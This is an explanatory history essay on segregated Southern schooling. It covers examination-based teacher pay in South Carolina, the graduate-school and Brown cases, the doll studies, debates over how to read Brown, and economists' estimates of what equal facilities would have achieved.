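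This rule was facially neutral, meaning that it did not mention group membership, but it could still leave a racial gap in pay. Suppose the state paid $1,200 for an A, $1,000 for a B or C, and $800 for a D. With the 1944 results, white teachers would average $1,062 and Black teachers $930. Yet any two teachers with the same certificate would earn the same salary, so the state would pass a parity test that compared teachers only within each certificate grade.

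The complaint in *Alston* depended on the claim that Black and white teachers with the same certificate did the same work. Under South Carolina's grades, certificates no longer corresponded to work. The Fourth Circuit later noted in *United States v. Chesterfield County School District* (1973) that a teacher's grade had no apparent effect on the duties a school could assign. The grade did affect how much the state contributed to the teacher's salary.

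### What the judge decided in Thompson v. Gibbes

The new system reached a federal court almost immediately. In *Thompson v. Gibbes* (1945), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of South Carolina, a Black teacher sued the school board of District No. 1 in Richland County. In 1941–42 the board had started some Black teachers at $675 a year, while no white teacher started below $900. It later raised the minimum to $900 for both races.

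The equal minimum did not make salaries equal. The board's records for the previous four years showed that every newly hired white teacher received more than every newly hired Black teacher with the same experience. Judge J. Waties Waring found this "too unusual and startling to be explained as a mere coincidence". The board replied that the white teachers had other, unlisted qualifications and that Black teachers were more plentiful. Waring rejected both explanations. The records listed far more experienced white teachers than Black ones, so experienced Black teachers seemed to be scarcer. Waring concluded that the old salaries reflected race.

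Waring then approved the state's new schedule, which set pay by education, experience and examination score. Examiners marked the papers without knowing the test-takers' race. Thompson's lawyers objected that many teachers would score badly because their preparation had been poor. Waring called this "entirely beside the point", since the state ran its schools for the benefit of pupils. He accepted that the schedule might hurt Black teachers more than white ones, or the reverse, but wrote that such results were "not matters to be considered by this court". His test was whether the state had removed race from the calculation.

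Waring did not mention the 1944 test results in his opinion, and under his reasoning they would have made no difference. He was applying formal equality, while Thompson's lawyers were objecting on grounds of substantive equality, because their objection concerned the schooling that Black teachers had received before they took the test.

State funds made up only about half of local teachers' pay, and the county could distribute the rest as it chose. Waring ordered the board to apply the state's tests to its own funds too, starting in April 1946, which the board had already resolved to do. The order Thompson won made his colleagues' full salaries depend on a test the state expected most of them to do badly on.

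### Whether the test identified better teachers

The case for the examination was based on pupils' interests. Southern states had underfunded the schools and colleges that trained Black teachers, and some of those teachers had probably learned less as a result. Because schools were segregated, any gaps in these teachers' knowledge would harm Black children. South Carolina said it wanted to reward teachers for improving. Candidates could take the test as often as they liked, and moving from a D to a C generally brought a larger raise than moving from a B to an A. Training and experience also raised pay regardless of the score.

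This argument depends on high scorers being better teachers, and the evidence for that was thin. The District Court for South Carolina upheld the test but acknowledged that it did not measure teaching skill. The test measured how well people had mastered the academic content of their training. That knowledge is relevant to teaching, and a state might reasonably require a minimum score. But a difference in scores is a weaker reason to pay one experienced teacher less than another for the same work year after year, without checking how well either one teaches.

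By the 1970s the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit company, ran the examination. It urged South Carolina to validate the passing score the state had set in 1969, and in 1974 it announced that it would stop reporting scores to the state. South Carolina then commissioned a study from ETS. By then the state was using the test to exclude people from teaching as well as to set pay. In 1969–70, one of its minimum scores eliminated about 41 percent of graduates from predominantly Black colleges and less than 1 percent of graduates from predominantly white ones.

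The federal government sued in 1975, and teachers' associations joined the case. The three judges held that the Constitution required proof that the state had intended to discriminate, and that officials' knowledge of the 1944 results was not enough. They observed that the share of Black teachers in South Carolina had stayed close to the Black share of its population, at 29.3 percent in 1975–76. That weakens the claim that the state had used the test to remove Black teachers, though segregated schools had maintained a separate demand for them for most of the period. It does not show whether the state paid them fairly. On pay, the judges found it reasonable to use the test as an inexpensive and reliable measure of a teacher's knowledge, which is one part of good teaching. They also rejected a claim under the Civil Rights Act, which can prohibit neutral practices that have unequal effects.

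The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion in *National Education Ass'n v. South Carolina* (1978). Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. White pointed out that South Carolina was the only state using the test to set pay, and that its developer advised against using it that way for experienced teachers. The ETS study had not compared scores with classroom performance. In White's view, it showed only that "a trained person could pass the test". He also noted that the state's new minimum scores were expected to disqualify 83 percent of Black applicants and 17.5 percent of white applicants.

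Courts started from different positions. In 1975 a federal court in North Carolina demanded objective proof that a minimum score was related to competence, but it withdrew the decision two years later. Education Week's *Courts* (1985) reported that judges had tended to question the fairness of particular procedures and criteria more than teacher testing itself.

### Comparing the two kinds of schedule

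Cascio and Lewis (2023) compared how pay changed in states that adopted the examination and states that did not. Their article, *Teacher Salaries and Racial Inequality in Educational Attainment in the Mid-Century South*, covers 421 counties in six states from the early 1930s to 1960 and was published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2024. Alabama, Louisiana, Tennessee and Virginia adopted statewide minimum salaries between 1946 and 1948 that depended only on training and experience. South Carolina used the examination statewide, and Florida used it in its large urban school systems.

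Across all six states, white teachers earned 85 percent more than Black teachers on average in 1939–40, and less than 5 percent more in 1959–60. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Impact of NAACP Lawsuits on Racial Gaps in Teachers' Pay* (2023), white teachers' pay advantage fell from 60 percent to 2 percent in the training-and-experience states, while an 8 percent advantage remained in the examination states.

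These figures come from *Legal Activism, State Policy, and Racial Inequality in Teacher Salaries* (Cascio and Lewis 2022), an earlier version of the research. The summary treats differences in logarithms as percentages, which makes little difference for small gaps but understates large ones. In dollars, white teachers in the training-and-experience states earned about 75 percent more than Black teachers before the lawsuits. In the examination states, white teachers earned about twice as much before the lawsuits and still earned about 7 percent more ten to fourteen years after the first suits.

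The gap in the examination states therefore started larger and shrank slightly more. State averages alone do not show that the examination slowed equalization, and they suggest that changes common to the whole region caused much of the narrowing. Margo estimates that growing demand for Black teachers and a shrinking supply contributed about equally to their raises in the 1940s. Many Black teachers had left for the armed forces, war industries or other jobs, and the number of Black men teaching elementary school in the South fell by 53 percent between 1942 and 1946.

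Cascio and Lewis compared counties to separate the effect of the schedules from these regional changes. Before the lawsuits, Black teachers earned less in counties where Black children made up a larger share of enrolment, which were also the counties where boards could divert the most money from Black schools. This difference between counties should disappear if a state made every county pay the same minimum for the same training and experience, but it could continue if pay also depended on test scores and scores were lowest where Black schools had been worst.

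The comparison has three steps, which is why economists call it a triple-difference estimate. Cascio and Lewis measured how Black teachers' pay varied with a county's Black enrolment share, then how that relationship changed after the lawsuits, and then how much the change differed between the two groups of states. In the training-and-experience states, the coefficient linking the logarithm of pay to enrolment share rose by 0.457. In the examination states it rose by 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The triple-difference estimate is

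0.457 − 0.015 = 0.442,

with a standard error of 0.093.

In training-and-experience states, Black teachers' pay rose about 20 percent more in a county where 50 percent of the pupils were Black than in one where 10 percent were. In examination states, it rose less than 1 percent more. Changes such as the wartime labour shortage would distort the estimate only if they affected heavily Black counties differently in the two groups of states. Black class sizes changed in nearly the same way in both groups, which is some evidence against such a difference. Adding controls for farming, cotton and local politics lowers the estimate to 0.323, which is still statistically significant.

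This result calls for caution because only two states used the examination, and Florida did not use it everywhere. Florida's 1955 minimum schedule prohibited counties from considering the scores, though it let them reward "superior teaching ability" in other ways. With so few states, some other difference between the groups could account for part of the result. The standard error treats counties as separate cases, so it probably understates that risk. Cascio and Lewis also had no county-level test scores to check the explanation directly.

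The evidence supports a limited version of Baker's argument. In states that used the examination, Black teachers still earned least where Black children were most numerous, but the average pay gap was far smaller than before.

### Effects on pupils and on white schools

Cascio and Lewis then used the pay differences created by the new schedules to estimate how higher pay for Black teachers affected children. They could track grade progression in four of the states by dividing the number of pupils in a grade by the number in the grade below a year earlier. A 1 percent raise for Black teachers increased Black children's progression from sixth to seventh grade by about 0.4 percentage points.

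In the average training-and-experience county, the schedules raised Black teachers' pay by about 14 percent, roughly a tenth of the total growth in their pay over the period. That would have increased progression from sixth to seventh grade by about 5 percentage points, while the actual rate rose from 81 to 98 percent between 1939–40 and 1959–60. The effect between fourth and fifth grade was smaller. For most other grades the estimates are close to zero or too imprecise, and it is hard to see why better-paid teachers would help in sixth grade but not in fifth or seventh. The estimates for 18- and 19-year-olds are also too imprecise to show whether more of them finished high school.

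These results are more modest than those in the 2022 version, which used 376 counties and gave more weight to large ones. That version measured progression from sixth grade to ninth. It concluded that raises for Black teachers had encouraged more Black children to continue to high school, and that the raises explained 37 to 46 percent of the narrowing of the racial gap in continuation. The later version examines each grade separately and finds the clearest gains before high school.

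The raises had a larger effect on the gap between Black and white children than on Black children alone, because white children's progression grew more slowly where Black teachers gained most. However, few of the estimates for white children are statistically significant on their own. The raises account for about a third of the narrowing in the gap between first and second grade, and close to 90 percent between sixth and seventh.

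Money is the likely reason. States increased their school aid, but heavily Black counties had more raises to pay for. The extra aid may not have covered them, so boards may have had to use money they would otherwise have spent on white schools. In the 2022 version, this was an inference from white pupils' results, and the later version adds some direct evidence. White school terms lengthened less in heavily Black counties of the training-and-experience states, a difference of about three days a year between the two example counties. White class sizes may also have fallen more slowly, but that estimate is not statistically significant. White teachers' pay shows no comparable loss.

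Black teachers gained and white schools continued to improve, so this was not levelling down in the sense of Harlan's objection in Cumming. White schools lost the money that boards had been taking from Black schools, so the losses were largest in the counties that had gained most from the old arrangement.

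## How the courts moved from unequal facilities to Brown, 1938 to 1954

While Black teachers were suing over pay, the NAACP also sued on behalf of Black students whom state universities had turned away. A state whose only law school excluded Black applicants had no separate school that it could claim was equal, so these cases were stronger than most suits over school buildings.

### Gaines: no law school in the state

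Lloyd Gaines graduated in 1935 from Lincoln University, Missouri's state institution for Black students, which had no law school. The University of Missouri's law school refused him because of his race. State law allowed Lincoln's governing board to open a law department when it thought this necessary and practicable. Until then, the board could pay for Gaines to study in a neighboring state. Kansas, Nebraska, Iowa and Illinois had state law schools that admitted Black students from other states.

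Missouri's highest court found little difference between the educations on offer, since the five schools used much the same casebooks and Missouri would pay the full tuition. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "beside the point". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared only what Missouri provided within its borders, which was a law school for white residents and none for Black residents. It did not matter that no Black student had ever applied to study law at Lincoln, because the right belonged to the individual, as the Court had held in *McCabe*.

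Missouri and the Court disagreed about where the parity test applied, and that disagreement decided the case. But the ruling still allowed the state to build a second law school, and it did. According to The Saint Louis Story's *University of Missouri School of Law and Equality of Access*, the NAACP sued again, arguing that the new school could not match the old one. Gaines then disappeared, and the case ended in 1940 without a decision on whether the schools were equal.

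### Sweatt: two law schools in Texas

Heman Sweatt applied to the University of Texas Law School in 1946, when Texas had no law school for Black students. A state judge gave Texas six months to provide one. The first version of the new school was to borrow four professors from the university, who would keep their offices there. Few of the 10,000 books for its library had arrived. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Texas had opened a more substantial school. The first three rows of this table come from the Court's opinion in *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), and the other two follow from them.

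| | University of Texas | New school for Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time professors | 16 | 5 |
| Students | 850 | 23 |
| Library volumes | 65,000 | 16,500 |
| Students per full-time professor | 53 | 4.6 |
| Volumes per student | 76 | 717 |

The new school was far ahead per student. Chief Justice Fred Vinson used totals and found the University of Texas superior in faculty, library and range of courses. Totals are probably the right measure for a library, since a student can use every book in it, and for the range of courses, since five professors cannot teach as many specialized courses as sixteen. The ratio of students to professors is a better measure of individual attention, and Texas could have argued at length for using it if the Court had considered only what could be counted.

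Vinson gave more weight to qualities "incapable of objective measurement", such as the faculty's reputation, the alumni's influence, and the school's traditions and prestige. These intangible factors had played little part in earlier cases. He added that the new school excluded the racial groups that made up 85 percent of the state's population, including most of the lawyers, judges, jurors and witnesses Sweatt would meet in practice.

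Vinson rejected the argument that the state treated both races equally by also barring white students from the Black school. He wrote that this "overlooks realities", because nobody with a free choice between the two schools would find the decision close. His answer undercuts the symmetry that Justice Brown had relied on in Plessy.

Texas could buy more books and hire more professors, but it could not give the separate school a long list of distinguished alumni, or let Sweatt study alongside the other 85 percent without ending segregation in the law school. The Court ordered the university to admit him but declined to reconsider Plessy. Officially, Sweatt won because the two schools were unequal.

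### McLaurin: the same university, a separate seat

George McLaurin had a master's degree when he applied to the University of Oklahoma for a doctorate in education. After a court ruled that the state had to provide the course, Oklahoma's legislature allowed his admission on condition that the university taught him "upon a segregated basis". At first he had to sit in a room adjoining the classroom, use a desk on the library's mezzanine, and eat at a different time from everyone else. For a while his part of the classroom had a rail around it and a sign reading "Reserved For Colored".

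The university had dropped the worst of this before the justices heard the case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents for Higher Education* (1950), McLaurin now sat in the same classroom as white students, in a row reserved for Black students. He had an assigned table on the library's main floor and another in the cafeteria, where he could stand in line and talk with classmates but had to eat apart. There was no sign that his seats were worse placed than the others.

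McLaurin's case is the hardest for a rule based on counting facilities. He had the same professors, lectures, books and food as everyone else, so he was equal on every tangible factor a judge could list. The Court still ruled for him unanimously. Vinson wrote that the restrictions impaired McLaurin's ability "to study, to engage in discussions and exchange views with other students". He inferred this from the restrictions themselves, without citing grades or tests.

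Counting one more quantity, such as the number of classmates a student may sit with, would not save the rule. Every segregated school would fail on that measure, however good its buildings, so the test would no longer distinguish one segregated school from another.

Oklahoma also argued that classmates might shun McLaurin even without the rules. Vinson thought this irrelevant. Other students could choose to avoid him, but the state could not deprive him of the chance to win their acceptance.

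### Briggs: South Carolina concedes and starts building

The South Carolina case began in 1947, when a Black father in Clarendon County asked for a school bus. According to the National Park Service's *equalization schools of south carolina*, Judge Waring told the NAACP to sue for desegregation instead of equal schools. Waring had approved the state's examination-based teacher pay in 1945.

The National Park Service's *Court Decisions* reprints the rulings in *Briggs v. Elliott* and the cases that joined it. The *Briggs* plaintiffs, 46 children and 20 adults, had prepared to prove both that the schools were unequal and that segregation itself did harm. When the trial opened in May 1951, the school officials' lawyer admitted that the Black schools were "not substantially equal" to the white ones, which the officials had denied in writing about five months earlier. They now asked for time,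 since the legislature had just authorized up to $75 million in bonds for school building, backed by a 3 percent sales tax.

Judge John Parker, writing for two of the three judges, ordered officials to equalize the schools promptly and report within six months. He refused to end segregation because he thought the inequality came from how officials had administered the law, not from the law itself. By admitting that the schools were unequal, South Carolina had therefore protected its segregation law. Parker thought Sweatt and McLaurin did not apply, because children in ordinary schools were not making professional contacts and the law had to respect parents' wishes about their children's companions.

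Waring dissented, concluding that "Segregation is per se inequality." He pointed out that nobody had printed the bonds, drawn plans for buildings or produced application forms, and that estimates for equalizing the buildings ran from $40 million to $80 million. If such an admission could dispose of a case, he wrote, these pupils would end up suing on behalf of their grandchildren. He also attacked South Carolina's rule that a child with one-eighth African ancestry was Black, asking why the state had chosen that fraction and how school trustees were supposed to know a child's ancestry.

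By March 1952, officials in Clarendon County, South Carolina, had raised Black teachers' salaries to the white level, bought $21,522.81 worth of furniture and equipment for Black schools, and started a bus service. A new Black high school was 40 percent complete, part of $516,960 in building projects for Black pupils in the newly merged district. Across the state, officials had approved $5.5 million in projects for Black schools and $2.0 million for white ones. The plaintiffs accepted these figures as true. The judges, now without Waring, found that the schools would be equal by September and again refused to end segregation.

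The state had tried this before. John Wrighten, who was Black, applied to the University of South Carolina's law school in 1946 and sued after it turned him down. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Somebody Had To Do It*, the state then set aside $200,000 for a separate law school building and $30,000 for its library. When asked about the expense, the white school's dean replied that "the price of prejudice is very high".

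The public schools cost more. By January 1955 the state had approved $124,329,394 in school construction, more than 60 percent of it for Black schools, according to Southern School News (1955), a newspaper that covered desegregation. Southern School News (1954) put 1952 enrolment at 182,437 Black pupils and 244,889 white pupils. On those figures, the state had approved at least $409 per Black pupil and at most $203 per white pupil. The Black schools' share, about $75 million, was near the top of the range in Waring's dissent. But the standard they had to match was rising, because white schools were also getting up to $50 million. Governor James Byrnes had agreed to the spending on white schools to satisfy white parents, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Equalization Schools*. The *Lighthouse and Informer*, a leading Black newspaper, thought it unfair to tax Black residents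 for improvements that the state should already have made.

A news story reposted by Educating South Carolina (2012) reports that the number of accredited Black high schools rose from 80 to 145 by 1957. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, most Black public schools had cafeterias, libraries, running water and gymnasiums for the first time. In Charleston County, a survey by the South Carolina Department of Archives and History found the new Black and white schools similar in construction, design and setting. By the end of 1955 state officials believed the two systems were substantially equal. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative calls that belief mistaken, and new construction alone could hardly prove the systems equal, since the white schools had a head start of decades.

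The state was open about the program's purpose. Byrnes kept it going after Brown, and the state commission in charge explained that modern buildings would "tend to keep the Negro in the Negro schools". Under the old rule, the state had built more for Black children because it feared losing segregation than it ever had because of its duty to provide equal schools. Once that threat had passed, the buildings depended on ordinary school budgets. When forty poor, rural and mostly Black districts sued the state in 1993, many of their schools were equalization schools that had become unsafe, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative.

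### Delaware: feature by feature

Two Delaware suits ended in the opposite remedy under the same doctrine. Ethel Belton, a fifteen-year-old from Claymont, traveled nine miles to Howard High School in Wilmington because the white high school near her home would not admit her. Shirley Bulah, who was eight, lived two miles from the Black elementary school in Hockessin. A school bus for white children passed her house, but the state refused to let her ride it to her own school.

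In *Belton v. Gebhart* (1952), Chancellor Collins Seitz of the Delaware Court of Chancery inspected the schools in person. Delaware Lawyer (2024) reports that he refused to give the state time to equalize them and ordered the white schools to admit the children at once. Delaware's Supreme Court reexamined the evidence and upheld the order. Its opinion, also in the National Park Service collection, compares the two high schools under eleven headings. The table lists some of the main items.

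| Feature | Claymont (white) | Howard (Black) | Substantially unequal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils per teacher | 20.1 | 24 | No |
| Teachers with a master's degree | 59% | 38% | No |
| Average physical education class | 24.9 | 43.7 | Yes |
| Site | 14 acres | 3.5 acres | Yes, counting Howard's annex |
| Distance from Belton's home | 1.5 miles | 9 miles | Yes, given the lack of transport |

Howard's teachers earned $169 a year more on average than Claymont's, its health services were better, and it offered seven vocational courses that Claymont did not. But twice a week, Belton had to walk nine blocks to Howard's dilapidated annex for typing and shorthand lessons that ended at half past five.

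A judge with evidence like this has to decide whether Howard's better nurses can make up for its crowded gymnasium. Both Delaware courts said no. If m_k is a school's score on feature k, with higher scores better, they required

m_k(white) − m_k(Black) ≤ e_k

for every substantial feature separately. They would not add the features into one total. This ruled out the defense of compensating inequalities that had succeeded in Augusta in 1899. Seitz and the higher court disagreed about what follows when a school fails on one feature. For Seitz that was enough, since it would probably hurt some child. The Supreme Court required proof that it hurt the child who was suing, because the right was personal.

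Judges still had to decide how much inequality to allow. Seitz had found the class sizes and teachers' training substantially unequal, but the three judges of the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, even though the facts were almost entirely undisputed. They also gave some weight to a composite score for the Hockessin schools' physical plant. An expert using a standard surveyor's scorecard had given the white school 594 points out of 644 and the Black school 281, although the Black school had fewer pupils per teacher, 22 compared with 28.

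South Carolina's judges had given officials time to equalize. Delaware's Supreme Court found such a delay inconsistent with rulings that the right to equal protection was "personal and present". Each year of waiting would deny these children what the court had just held they were owed. The decision was an advance for the plaintiffs, but a fragile one, because the court said that officials could ask to change the order once the Black schools were equal.

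Seitz had also found that segregation itself gave Black children inferior opportunities. He thought "separate but equal" should be rejected, but that only the U.S. Supreme Court could do it. Few other schools followed Claymont and Hockessin, and only three white districts in Delaware had admitted Black pupils by the end of the 1953–54 school year (Southern School News, 1954). State officials ordered the first Black students out during the appeal, then backed down after protests by students, parents and neighbors (Delaware Public Archives, 2026).

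### How Brown reached its conclusion

The U.S. Supreme Court heard the South Carolina and Delaware cases together with one from Prince Edward County, Virginia, and one from Topeka, Kansas, which gave the group its name. Topeka was the clearest test of segregation itself, because the trial judges found the buildings, courses and teachers comparable. The city had eighteen white elementary schools and four Black ones. Black children often had farther to travel, but the city bused them for free. Judge Walter Huxman wrote that if separating students inside one school was unlawful, as in McLaurin, it was difficult to see why separate schools were any different. He ruled against the families anyway, because only the Supreme Court could overrule Plessy.

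Chief Justice Earl Warren announced the unanimous decision on May 17, 1954. The Court had asked the lawyers what the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment intended for schools, but Warren found the answer "inconclusive", partly because public schooling had barely existed in the South in 1868. He noted that the lower courts in all four cases had found the tangible factors equal or becoming so, so the decision could not "turn on merely a comparison" of them.

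That premise was generous to the states. Only the Kansas judges had found equality in every respect. In Virginia the Court relied on the attorney general's word that the building program was complete, and the Delaware children had won because their schools were worse. But accepting the premise meant that states could no longer preserve segregation by improving facilities. If Warren had ruled on the gaps that remained, every school board in the South could have responded by contracting for new buildings, as Clarendon County had.

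The rest of the argument, in the text reprinted by the National Park Service, has three steps. First, a state that offers public education must make it available to all on equal terms. Second, equality includes intangible factors, as Sweatt and McLaurin had established for graduate students, and these factors matter even more for children. Third, separating children solely because of race "generates a feeling of inferiority as to their status in the community". The Topeka judges had found that this feeling affected a child's motivation to learn, and that the effect was greater when the law required the separation. Warren adopted their finding, said that "modern authority" supported it, and rejected anything in Plessy to the contrary. He concluded that "Separate educational facilities are inherently unequal."

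Justice Brown had blamed any sense of inferiority on Black people's own reading of the law in Plessy, but Warren treated it as a real effect of segregation on children. The Court postponed deciding how and when to desegregate.

### The doll studies

The "modern authority" was seven works listed in a footnote. The first was a 1950 report by the psychologist Kenneth Clark, who had also testified for the Clarendon families. Clark's best-known evidence came from experiments that he and his wife, Mamie Clark, published in *Racial Identification and Preference in Negro Children* (1947).

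The Clarks tested 253 Black children aged three to seven, 134 from segregated nursery schools and public schools in Arkansas and 119 from racially mixed ones in Springfield, Massachusetts. An experimenter showed each child four dolls that were identical except that two had brown skin and black hair and two had white skin and yellow hair. The experimenter asked for the doll the child would like to play with, the "nice" doll, and the one that "looks bad", among other requests, before asking which doll looked like the child. About two-thirds of the children chose a white doll to play with, and 59 percent chose a brown doll as the one that looked bad. The results differed by region.

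| Choice | Segregated schools, Arkansas | Mixed schools, Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| White doll to play with | 62% | 72% |
| White doll as "nice" | 52% | 68% |
| Brown doll as "looks bad" | 49% | 71% |

For the trial, Kenneth Clark repeated the test with sixteen Clarendon County children aged six to nine. Ten preferred the white doll, and eleven said the brown doll looked bad. Seven picked the white doll as the one most like themselves.

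The regional figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that segregated schools caused the preference, since it was stronger in the mixed schools. The sociologist Ernest van den Haag raised this objection in 1960. Clark had already argued in *Prejudice and Your Child* (1955) that Southern children seemed calmer because they had come to accept a lower status as normal. He may be right, but if a strong preference for the white doll and a weaker one both count as signs of damage from segregation, the test cannot show that segregation was the cause.

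The Clarendon test included only sixteen children and had no comparison group. Some of the children in the earlier study were only three years old, so they had probably learned their preferences outside school. It is also unclear what a child's choice of doll reveals about his opinion of himself. The psychologist William Cross argued in *Shades of Black* (1991) that researchers had confused attitudes toward a racial group with personal self-esteem, which can vary independently. The experiments are reasonable evidence that young Black children had learned from the society around them to place a low value on dark skin, but weak evidence about the effect of separate schools with equal facilities.

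The legal philosopher Edmond Cahn supported the Brown decision, but warned in 1955 that constitutional rights should not rest on such "flimsy" foundations. He doubted that they did, since anyone could see that segregation was a public humiliation. The Court's footnote also cited evidence closer to the legal question. For a 1948 article, Max Deutscher and Isidor Chein surveyed 849 social scientists, and about 90 percent of the 517 who replied thought that enforced segregation harmed the segregated group psychologically, even with equal facilities. The survey measured expert opinion rather than effects on children. The Topeka finding that Warren quoted came from the testimony of another psychologist, Louisa Holt, and did not depend on the doll tests.

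### What Brown decided

The plainest reading of the Brown opinion is that segregated schools are unlawful because they harm Black children's minds and education. If so, defenders of segregation could try to disprove the harm. White parents and children tried this in Savannah, Georgia, after joining a desegregation suit on the school board's side. In 1963 a federal trial judge accepted their experts' testimony that separate schools were better for both races, and ruled against the Black plaintiffs. The appeals court reversed, treating Brown as a rule of law that no trial judge could reopen with new witnesses. The Supreme Court had itself moved beyond evidence about children soon after Brown, when it struck down segregation on public beaches, golf courses and buses in brief orders that gave no findings about anyone's education or feelings.

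Herbert Wechsler, a Columbia law professor who welcomed the result of Brown, criticized these orders in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* (1959). He thought judges had to decide by neutral principles, meaning reasons they would apply in other cases regardless of who benefited. He doubted that Brown rested on the evidence of harm, and looked for a principle that could support the decision instead. He thought the real issue was freedom of association, which segregation denied to people who wanted to mix, while integration forced association on people who did not. Wechsler could not find a neutral reason to prefer one group's wishes, though he hoped someone else would. He recalled that when he and the Black lawyer Charles Houston were working on a case, they had to go to Washington's Union Station to eat lunch together, and wrote that Houston had not suffered more than he had.

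Charles Black, a Yale law professor who had helped with the NAACP's briefs, replied in *The Lawfulness of the Segregation Decisions* (1960). He argued that the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to put Black people at a significant disadvantage because of their race, and that Southern segregation was unlawful because it did so massively and deliberately. He saw no need for psychological evidence of the disadvantage, since white Southerners had imposed the system after slavery, alongside all-white elections, and everyone who lived under it knew what it meant. The "equal" facilities had almost never been equal. Black thought laughter was the proper reply to anyone who still maintained that segregation treated both races alike. He accepted that integration would limit some white people's freedom to avoid Black people, but held that the Amendment had already settled that conflict in favor of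 equality.

Black has the better argument about the South of 1954. Wechsler's symmetry has the same weakness as Justice Brown's thought experiment in Plessy, because it compares two people's wishes about whom to associate with and leaves out the system that put one of them in the inferior position. But to apply Black's principle, judges must decide what a practice means in its society, which was easy in Clarendon County and is harder where a rule's history is mixed or its effects are disputed.

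Lawyers now call Black's view an anti-subordination reading, because it condemns laws that keep a group in a lower position. Under its main rival, the anti-classification reading, Brown forbids governments to sort people by race for any purpose. The best support for this second reading comes from *Bolling v. Sharpe*, which the Court decided the same day as Brown. Bolling concerned schools in the District of Columbia, where the Fourteenth Amendment does not apply. Warren's opinion in that case called racial classifications "constitutionally suspect" and said that school segregation served no proper government purpose, without mentioning feelings of inferiority. In Brown, however, the Court did not quote Harlan's statement that the Constitution is color-blind, and it limited its ruling to public education.

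The two readings led to the same result for segregated schools in 1954, but they lead to different results when officials use race to bring children together. In *Parents Involved* (2007), a closely divided Supreme Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that assigned pupils partly by race to keep schools mixed. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Robert Carter, one of the NAACP's lawyers in Brown, who had told the Court that states had no authority to use race in providing educational opportunities. Carter, by then a federal judge, objected that in the 1950s states had used race only to deny Black children opportunities. The readings also differ over rules that never mention race. An anti-classification judge would have little objection to South Carolina's teacher examination, whereas an anti-subordination judge would ask whether it kept Black teachers in lower pay grades.

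### Du Bois on separate schools

Some Black educators had doubts about integration long before Brown. Du Bois left the NAACP in 1934 after a dispute over segregation, and the next year he published *Does the Negro Need Separate Schools?* in the *Journal of Negro Education*. "Theoretically, the Negro needs neither segregated schools nor mixed schools," he wrote. "What he needs is Education." Du Bois thought this required teachers who knew their pupils' lives and believed in them. He argued that a Black child in a mixed school with hostile teachers and classmates, learning nothing true about Black history, might be worse off than in a good Black school. He agreed that a mixed school was the better foundation if other things were equal, but he thought that in much of the country they were not. He criticized Black schools with poor teachers and wretched buildings just as severely.

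Du Bois and Warren both judged schools by intangible factors. Warren considered the message legal separation sent to a child, and Du Bois considered how the adults in the building would treat that child. These factors may favor different schools. Du Bois's argument does not justify the laws the Court struck down, because those laws left Black parents no choice, and a good Black school could stay open without barring its pupils from every other school. But his argument is a reason not to read "inherently unequal" as a claim that any mostly Black school must be inferior.

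Du Bois's concern was also practical. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, Black South Carolinians were often divided over desegregation, partly because it threatened all-Black schools and the jobs of the teachers and principals who ran them. White school boards would still decide which buildings to close and which staff to keep.

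## Would equal facilities have closed the gaps? Estimates made since 1980

Few Southern states came close to running equal schools before 1954, so nobody could observe what obeying the "equal" half of the rule would have achieved. Since the 1980s, economic historians have tried to estimate this from the inequality that existed. Some counties gave Black children longer terms or smaller classes than others did, and researchers can check whether those children learned more and later earned more.

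The usual method starts with an outcome Y, such as months spent at school, and estimates how it varies with school characteristics S and family characteristics F:

Y = α + βS + γF.

The researcher then gives Black children the average white value of S, leaves their families as they were, and recalculates the gap. The share of the gap that equal schools would have closed is

β(S_w − S_b) / (Y_w − Y_b).

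Researchers usually estimate the equation separately for each race, which gives two values of β, and the choice between them can change the answer a great deal. Margo prefers the value for Black children because enforcing the rule would have changed Black schools, and this value measures how Black children responded to better schools.

### School attendance in 1900

Margo applied the method to 2,020 Southern children aged 5 to 16 in the 1900 census, 868 of them Black. Black children averaged 1.3 months of school that year and white children 2.4, including those who never attended. Margo matched each child to four county figures for schools of the child's race: schools per 1,000 children, length of term, teachers per 100 pupils and average teachers' pay. He took the family characteristics from the census. About half of the Black heads of household could read and write, compared with 84 percent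 of white heads.

| What becomes equal | Share of gap closed, Black coefficients | Share of gap closed, white coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All school characteristics | 76% | 53% |
| All school characteristics except teachers' pay | 40% | 45% |
| Parents' literacy | 56% | 59% |
| Parents' literacy, occupation and homeownership | 74% | 83% |

Most of the racial difference in teachers' pay reflected discrimination, and only some reflected differences in training, so the first row overstates the effect equal schools would have had and the second understates it. The upper figure of 76 percent is also uncertain, because including pay nearly doubles the estimate even though the coefficient on pay for Black children is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

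The shares for schools and families add up to more than 100 percent. In the model, Black children attended for 0.93 months less than white children, but they would have attended for 0.73 months more if every characteristic in the model had been equal. The measured disadvantages therefore reduced Black children's attendance by 1.66 months, and something outside the model offset part of that loss. Margo attributes this to Black parents' strong desire to educate their children. The effects of schools and families also overlap because attendance cannot fall below zero, so how much a better school raises it depends on how likely the family was to send the child at all.

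### Literacy and reading scores

For evidence on learning as well as attendance, Margo used Alabama's school censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940, which recorded how many people aged 7 to 20 in each county could read and write. Black literacy rose from 68 to 88 percent, and the gap with white literacy shrank from 20 to 8 percentage points. School terms of equal length and equal spending on instruction would have closed another 15 to 55 percent of the gap, depending on the year and the method. Neither the value of school buildings nor the share of schools with a single teacher had a detectable effect.

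Much of that range comes from how the estimates handle differences between counties. One version compares counties with each other as well as over time. Using the Black coefficients, it implies that equal schools would have closed 55 percent of the 1940 gap. Another version compares each county only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of lasting county traits, such as wealth or race relations, and lowers the figure to 20 percent. Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting traits of the counties that had better Black schools. However, the second version discards much of the variation in schools, so its estimate of the effect of spending on Black literacy is very imprecise.

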